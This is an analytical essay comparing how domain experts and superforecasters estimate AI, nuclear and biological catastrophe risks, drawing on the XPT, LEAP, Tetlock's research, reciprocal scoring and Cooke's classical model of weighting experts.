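### People who fear one risk tend to fear the others

The institute also found that estimates were "highly correlated across topics": participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risk too. The announcement doesn't include a coefficient, so it is unclear how strong the relationship is. Some connection is reasonable, since AI could help someone make a pathogen or start a war. But a person learns very little about missile warning systems by studying how viruses spread, and if the estimates depended on separate bodies of knowledge, they should vary more independently.

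One explanation is that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Some think a single failure could bring down civilisation, while others are impressed by how much it has survived. If specialists form this outlook before they study a particular risk, their knowledge mostly supplies the details of a disaster they already considered likely or unlikely. Recruiting more specialists with the same outlook would then make a panel look more authoritative without adding much independent evidence.

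Alternatively, people may share a view of the danger but differ in how they turn it into numbers. Two forecasters might both consider nuclear extinction very unlikely, but one writes 1% because it feels tiny and the other writes 0.001%. In that case, the specialists' knowledge could be good but hard to see in their probabilities. A reader would learn more from how they rank risks, or from how much they think a given event would raise them.

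The nuclear forecasts offer some support for this second explanation. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 range from 4% down to 0.001%, a factor of 4,000. The nuclear experts' medians on the same questions range from 8% to 0.02%, a factor of 400. The experts' median for catastrophe is about twice the superforecasters' at every date, but their median for extinction is 7.4 times as high for 2100 and 20 times as high for 2030. A reluctance to write very small numbers would explain why the gap on extinction is wider for the earlier date, whereas it is hard to see what fact about nuclear weapons would.

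In the 2024 panel, experts and superforecasters also held similar views on questions that didn't ask for probabilities. They chose between statements on four disputed issues, including whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, and Williams and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. Both groups thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe, but the experts gave such fighting a 5% chance by 2030 and the superforecasters 1.8%.

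A tendency to inflate small probabilities can't explain all the differences between experts and superforecasters, however. Experts gave a 1% chance that some state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, while superforecasters gave 5%. Someone who inflated every small probability would not have given the lower figure. Karger and colleagues add that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That fits the idea that a forecaster's outlook has more influence when nobody can check the answer, though many short-range questions don't involve tiny probabilities that could be inflated.

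Organisers could separate the two explanations by giving panellists Karger's test on rare events. If the people who overestimate those events also give the highest estimates for every cause of extinction, how they use numbers probably explains much of the correlation. If they don't, the outlook is the better explanation.

### Where credentials help

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer biological panels about smaller and nearer events. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, making them a far better-qualified group than the XPT's 14.

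The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The institute gives no separate figure for superforecasters but says their results were similar, so the 84-fold gap between the two groups on extinction did not appear here.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel estimated the chance of an outbreak that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The paper doesn't report this figure by group, but the middle half of all the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again,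 after seeing one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. Their answers were noticeably closer together. The new evidence may have narrowed the disagreement, which months of debate in the XPT had failed to do, although some people may simply have moved towards the crowd.

Established credentials therefore go with closer agreement mainly when a profession has past cases to work from, as with natural epidemics, or when the outcome will be known within a few years. The 2024 nuclear panel is an exception, since its well-qualified experts put the risk five times as high as the superforecasters did. On extinction, agreement is no closer in the older professions than in AI research. An organiser who wanted a more reliable estimate of nuclear extinction risk would probably gain more by adding atmospheric scientists and agronomists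 to the panel than by requiring ten years of experience in nuclear policy instead of five.

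## Have the people classed as experts forecast better?

Well-qualified people can agree and still be wrong, so a more direct test is whether their past forecasts came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. He couldn't tell from their credentials which of them to believe. He began asking such people for probabilities and waiting to see what happened.

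### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses tens of thousands of forecasts made over about twenty years by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average, the experts did little or no better than they would have by giving each future the same chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They did better than a group of undergraduates.

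Specialists were no more accurate about the region they studied than experts from other fields who followed it in the news. If the same is true of extinction risks, dividing forecasters into domain experts and non-domain experts, as the XPT's organisers did, won't separate the good ones from the bad. How people reasoned mattered more. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds. They did worst when predicting the distant future of their own specialty, which is the kind of forecast that panels on extinction ask specialists to make.

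Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. The Good Judgment Project, which he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, entered the IARPA tournament from which most superforecasters come. The tournament used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04 and one who gives 50% scores 0.25, so lower scores are better.

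*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that, on more than 400 questions over four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of its daily forecasts across 200 questions. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, so that figure includes days when the outcome was already fairly clear.

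Some of the project's lead over the intelligence analysts may be due to the method of combining forecasts. The project used an algorithm to combine its forecasters' answers, whereas the analysts traded against one another in a market, and markets with few trades tend to do worse than well-combined polls. Even so, choosing people for past accuracy clearly worked, and the best of them stayed accurate in later years.

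None of this research compared superforecasters with leading scientists on a technical question. Big Think cautions that Tetlock's findings about experts in intelligence, geopolitics and social science may not carry over to biology or AI. A virologist who forecasts elections poorly may still know better than anyone else whether a certain mutation would make a virus spread.

### Why the record says little about rare events

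IARPA also wanted questions that were neither trivial nor impossible to forecast, so its question writers looked for events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the fall of Assad's government in Syria during 2013 or casualties in a naval clash in the South China Sea. Forecasters put the chance of extinction far below 10%.

Tetlock and colleagues expect superforecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though they stress that nobody knows how quickly. One reason is that the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities when the event doesn't happen. If two people give a disaster a 3% and a 0.38% chance and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by less than 0.001. If they then give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that does happen, their scores differ by 0.07, about 80 times as much. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent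 record while being careless about small probabilities.

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless against extreme events. In reply, Tetlock and colleagues used earlier tournament results to draw hypothetical curves showing how often forecasters must raise false alarms to catch a given share of real events. To catch half of them, ordinary forecasters would raise a false alarm in 31% of cases where no event occurs, and superforecasters in 16%. To catch 99%, the figures would be 96% and 90%. On these curves, better forecasters help less when missing an event is unacceptable, as it is with extinction.

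Taleb would instead take precautions against any danger that could ruin everything, without relying on estimated probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues reply that someone must still decide which dangers deserve expensive precautions, and that this requires judging how likely they are, whether or not anyone writes the judgment down. They have a point, because without such judgments anyone who can describe a frightening scenario could block any technology. But the need for these judgments doesn't show that anyone makes them well.

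### The XPT's first 38 results

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the XPT, so researchers could compare the two groups. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of these questions were known, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the total number of questions as 172, presumably because it counts some of the tournament's 59 questions once for each date they asked about.

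Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

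Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The no-change rule would also give extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would be right until the year humanity died out. So although beating the rule on ordinary questions is a reasonable test of skill, the participants' failure to do so is no reason to accept a zero probability of extinction.

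Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Weak evidence suggests these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

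The equal overall scores hide a clear difference on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems achieved.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
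| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four errors. If we count them as one result, the ratio falls to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is some evidence that the experts had better judgment but far from proof.

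The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both subjects, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. The specialists may have known more about AI, or people who enter a technical field may expect a lot from it. We can't tell from a few technologies which explanation is right.

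### From short-run accuracy to extinction

Accurate forecasters in the XPT did not tend to share one view of the long run. Two arguments that readers might make about extinction from AI assume that they did. One is that superforecasters have proven themselves and think extinction from AI unlikely, so it probably is. The other is that the experts were less surprised by AI, so their higher estimate is better.

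The institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave both high and low estimates of extinction risk, so selecting forecasters by short-run accuracy would not favor either view.

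The institute could easily have missed a weak relationship. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to tell reliably accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The XPT has 38 so far. If half of the variation in participants' scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 participants.

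Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation, because the 38 questions mostly tested whether people could judge the speed of technical change or recognise that an unlikely event would stay unlikely. Someone could forecast benchmark scores perfectly without knowing anything about how powerful AI might lead to extinction.

The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. According to Big Think, it will take 10 to 20 years before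 researchers can begin to say whether people who forecast accurately in the short run also do so in the long run.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Many more forecasts about AI can now be checked against results. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert in LEAP expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student in the field several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

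The LEAP panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, found with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and its library Mathlib confirmed that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann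 Hypothesis* (2026).

The experts did much better at forecasting whether AI would do this than when. They gave it a 60% chance by 2040, and it happened in 2026, which is consistent with that forecast. But spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years puts only 4% on each year, and people who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year less.

AI researchers had expected this to take longer. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

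Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone would have done well by taking what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it in six to eighteen months instead. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

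Unlike outside experts, the leaders could see unreleased models and decided how much to spend on the next ones. Their accuracy is a reason to value inside knowledge when forecasting what AI will soon be able to do. It is a weaker reason to trust their views on extinction, because nobody can settle that question by looking at an unreleased model.

Todd's ranking also matches the order of how much progress each group expected. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate in a period of fast progress, just as anyone who expected little of carbon capture did well in the XPT. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern one technology over one short period, so they are closer to one independent test than to a dozen. On one slower-moving question, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

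Some of the errors came from gaps in technical knowledge. Todd was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that when benchmark scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is followed by one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved. A specialist who had studied earlier benchmarks might have avoided the second mistake.

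*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years, predicted faster progress than almost anyone else did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), grading their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Before that revision, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By either method, they came closer than most people who had thought the scenario absurd. That supports their judgment about the speed of AI progress, but the more frightening parts of the scenario are still untested.

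### Who changed their minds?

Superforecasters may do better if they can revise their forecasts. In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues predicted that the most useful participants would be people who keep adjusting short-range forecasts, more than visionaries who see far ahead. Panellists in LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, had a chance to show this when they forecast AI's impact by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

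The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers with those the same people had given nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, so nine months of visible progress cut the gap between the two groups by more than half. Months of argument in the XPT had not brought the groups together in this way.

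By then, the superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts on some questions, so a group that underestimated AI progress in 2022 may not keep doing so. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

AI progress was still surprising both groups. When the round opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success in METR's tests was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a new model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, AI had made about five-sixths of the gain the median expert expected by December.

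Superforecasters are good at short-range questions because they revise their forecasts in response to events. They appear to do this when news about AI shows that powerful systems are coming sooner. But evidence about whether such systems can end humanity may arrive too late to be useful, so this habit helps less on the longest-range questions.

### Predicting what other people will say

For its long-range questions, the XPT relied on reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into separate teams, and asks each person to predict the median of the other team's forecasts.

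Suppose five members of Team B put the chance of some disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, so the median is 2%. If Amira on Team A predicted 3%, she missed by one percentage point, and if Ben predicted 10%, he missed by eight. If the penalty is the square of the miss, Amira loses 1 and Ben loses 64, and the organiser can pay them the next day.

The method is supposed to encourage honest work because each team expects the other to be careful. If Amira thinks Team B will research the question well and come close to the truth, her best prediction of Team B's median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

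Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters could win the prize without doing any work. For example, if they all expect each other to write zero, they can all write zero. To rule this out, the researchers assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that careful research leads everyone to the same answer. The last assumption looks false for extinction, since months of research and argument left the XPT's experts and superforecasters almost as far apart as before.

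In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly told some that prizes would go to the most accurate, some that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest that winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

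This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on short-range questions. But the answers were known within a month, and both the participants and the panel could look up current figures. Accurate people give similar forecasts on such questions because they can base them on the same facts. Forecasters of extinction have no comparable facts to guide them, so they might agree because they share a mistake.

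A specialist trying to predict the other team's median should ignore anything she knows that the team doesn't, because it won't affect that median. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams are unlikely to miss useful information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But if the knowledge comes from ten years in a laboratory, each generalist's chance might be 0.1%, and the whole team would miss it 95% of the time. Even if one person found it, the median would hardly move until about half the team believed it.

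In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities for catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If this skill is a sign of good judgment, the result supports the lower estimates. But these people might have predicted well because they held common opinions. In the tournament's journal paper, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, as would happen if they assumed others' views were closer to their own than they really were.

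A simple model shows how this could favour low estimates. Suppose the true median is 1%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% guesses 10.5% and misses by 9.5 points, while someone whose own estimate is 0.01% guesses about 0.5% and misses by about half a point. Both misjudge other people in the same way, but the worried person is penalised far more. An organiser who picked the top scorers would therefore get low estimates, whichever of the two was right about the disaster. Scoring the misses as ratios instead of percentage points would reduce the bias, though people with unusual opinions would still tend to score worse.

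Predicting what opponents think has some value, since it usually requires understanding their reasons. Karger and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and advise caution until it has been validated against actual outcomes. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that some of the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that ties between these forecasters and others worried about AI could explain the pattern.

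### Weighting experts by a test

An organiser can test experts instead of guessing which ones are good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions on the same subject as the real ones, whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each quantity, they give three numbers: one they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

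These numbers divide the possibilities into four ranges. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 answer in the lowest range, 9 in each of the middle ranges and 1 in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that fell in each range and *p*<sub>i</sub> the share that should have, the score for *N* questions is

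1 − F(2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>i</sub>)),

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which measures how much narrower an expert's ranges are than a flat spread over all plausible values. Making the ranges a third as wide adds roughly 1 to the score. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and the model can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff.

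Here are two invented experts, a cautious one called Alba and a confident one called Bruno.

| | Alba | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four ranges | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

Bruno's ranges are about a third as wide as Alba's, which doubles his informativeness, but too many answers fell outside them. If Alba puts the chance of some disaster at 1% and Bruno puts it at 10%, a plain average is 5.5%, while these weights give about 2.6%. If one more answer had fallen below Bruno's ranges and one more above them, making the counts 4, 6, 6 and 4, his calibration would have dropped to 0.006, his weight to about 1%, and the combined estimate to 1.1%. Overconfidence sharply reduces an expert's weight in this model, and a couple of test questions can decide whether an expert has any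 real influence on the estimate.

The method suits subjects where similar events recur. Scientists used it to assess the danger from the volcano on Montserrat, where experts could be tested on eruptions and measurements similar to those they had to judge. For extinction, an organiser has to test forecasters on other subjects, and the choice of subject would largely determine the weights. A test using the XPT's AI questions would favour the domain experts. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which puts that outcome outside a 90% range, while the experts' 8.6% keeps it inside. A test on hydrogen prices and carbon capture might well favour the superforecasters.

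Ordinary test questions also reveal little about how well people estimate very small probabilities. About a tenth of the answers fall outside Alba's ranges, as they should, but that doesn't show whether events she calls one in a thousand happen one time in a thousand or one in fifty. To choose between 0.38% and 3%, an organiser would need about a hundred independent dangers to which the two groups had given those same figures. If the true chance of each were 3%, at least one would happen about 95% of the time, and if it were 0.38%, about 32% of the time. An organiser could compile such a list from factory explosions or dam failures, but nobody can write a hundred such questions about the end of humanity.
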